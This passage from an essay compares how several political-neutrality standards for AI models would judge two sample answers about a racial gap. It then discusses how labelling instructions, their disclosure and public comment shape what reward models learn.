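| Executive order, read with its statement of purpose | Probably Y | Not covered by the neutrality principle |
| GSA's final clause | Unclear | Not covered by its duty of accuracy |
| OpenAI's five kinds of bias | X | As bias, unless there is a valid reason |
| Anthropic's paired test | Neither, without a matching prompt | As a separate failing |
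| Fisher and colleagues' reasonable pluralism | X | As a different approximation of neutrality |

On this reading, the order favours Y because the user never raised systemic racism, a concept the order treats as part of a dogma. But the truth-seeking principle would favour X if evidence shows that discrimination contributed to the gap, and a developer who disclosed a policy of including the explanation might comply anyway. The GSA's clause doesn't settle the question either, since X might be a more accurate answer or might contain unsolicited ideological content.

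OpenAI's definition favours X if the judge thinks the viewpoint Y leaves out is one of several legitimate ones. Anthropic's test can't score either response on its own because it needs two opposing requests, such as one for an essay arguing that racism explains the gap and one for an essay arguing that individual choices do. Anthropic's separate list of ideal behaviours probably favours X, since it asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no consensus.

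If one group of annotators followed OpenAI's definition and another followed this reading of the order, the first could unanimously choose X and the second Y, without any annotator's politics affecting a label. A reward model trained on either set of labels would still learn one side's view of what a neutral answer includes.

None of these standards measures neutral effects. Fisher and colleagues explain that this would be difficult because nobody can be sure what consequences a response will have, and that judging a developer's intentions instead, as the order does, requires knowledge outsiders don't have.

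### What instructions can achieve

Instructions can make labels more consistent. Two users who ask similar questions about medicines should not get different treatment because one annotator was more cautious than another. But if a rule is bad, all the annotators who follow it make the same mistake. When annotators use their own judgement, they make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out.

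Designers can also disclose the rule. A useful disclosure would include the order of priorities, any numerical thresholds and the topics annotators should treat as open questions. Anthropic published its prompts and its judge's full instructions, while OpenAI's post includes only a simplified version of the grading instructions. Even complete instructions don't show how annotators handled cases the rules didn't settle, so designers would need to publish examples of those too. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a process gives a false impression of ethical compliance. A company could do this by publishing admirable principles while leaving most of the hard choices to annotators.

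People can contest a written rule more easily than a pattern in thousands of labels. The GSA revised its clause after companies and civil liberties groups explained what was wrong with the drafts, and it received more than 75 comments in the summer of 2026 alone. Labelling instructions could go through a similar process. If annotators also recorded which clause they relied on, designers could find every label that depended on the rule about seeing a doctor. A patients' group that objected to the rule could then ask the company to relabel those pairs, retrain the reward model and publish what changed.
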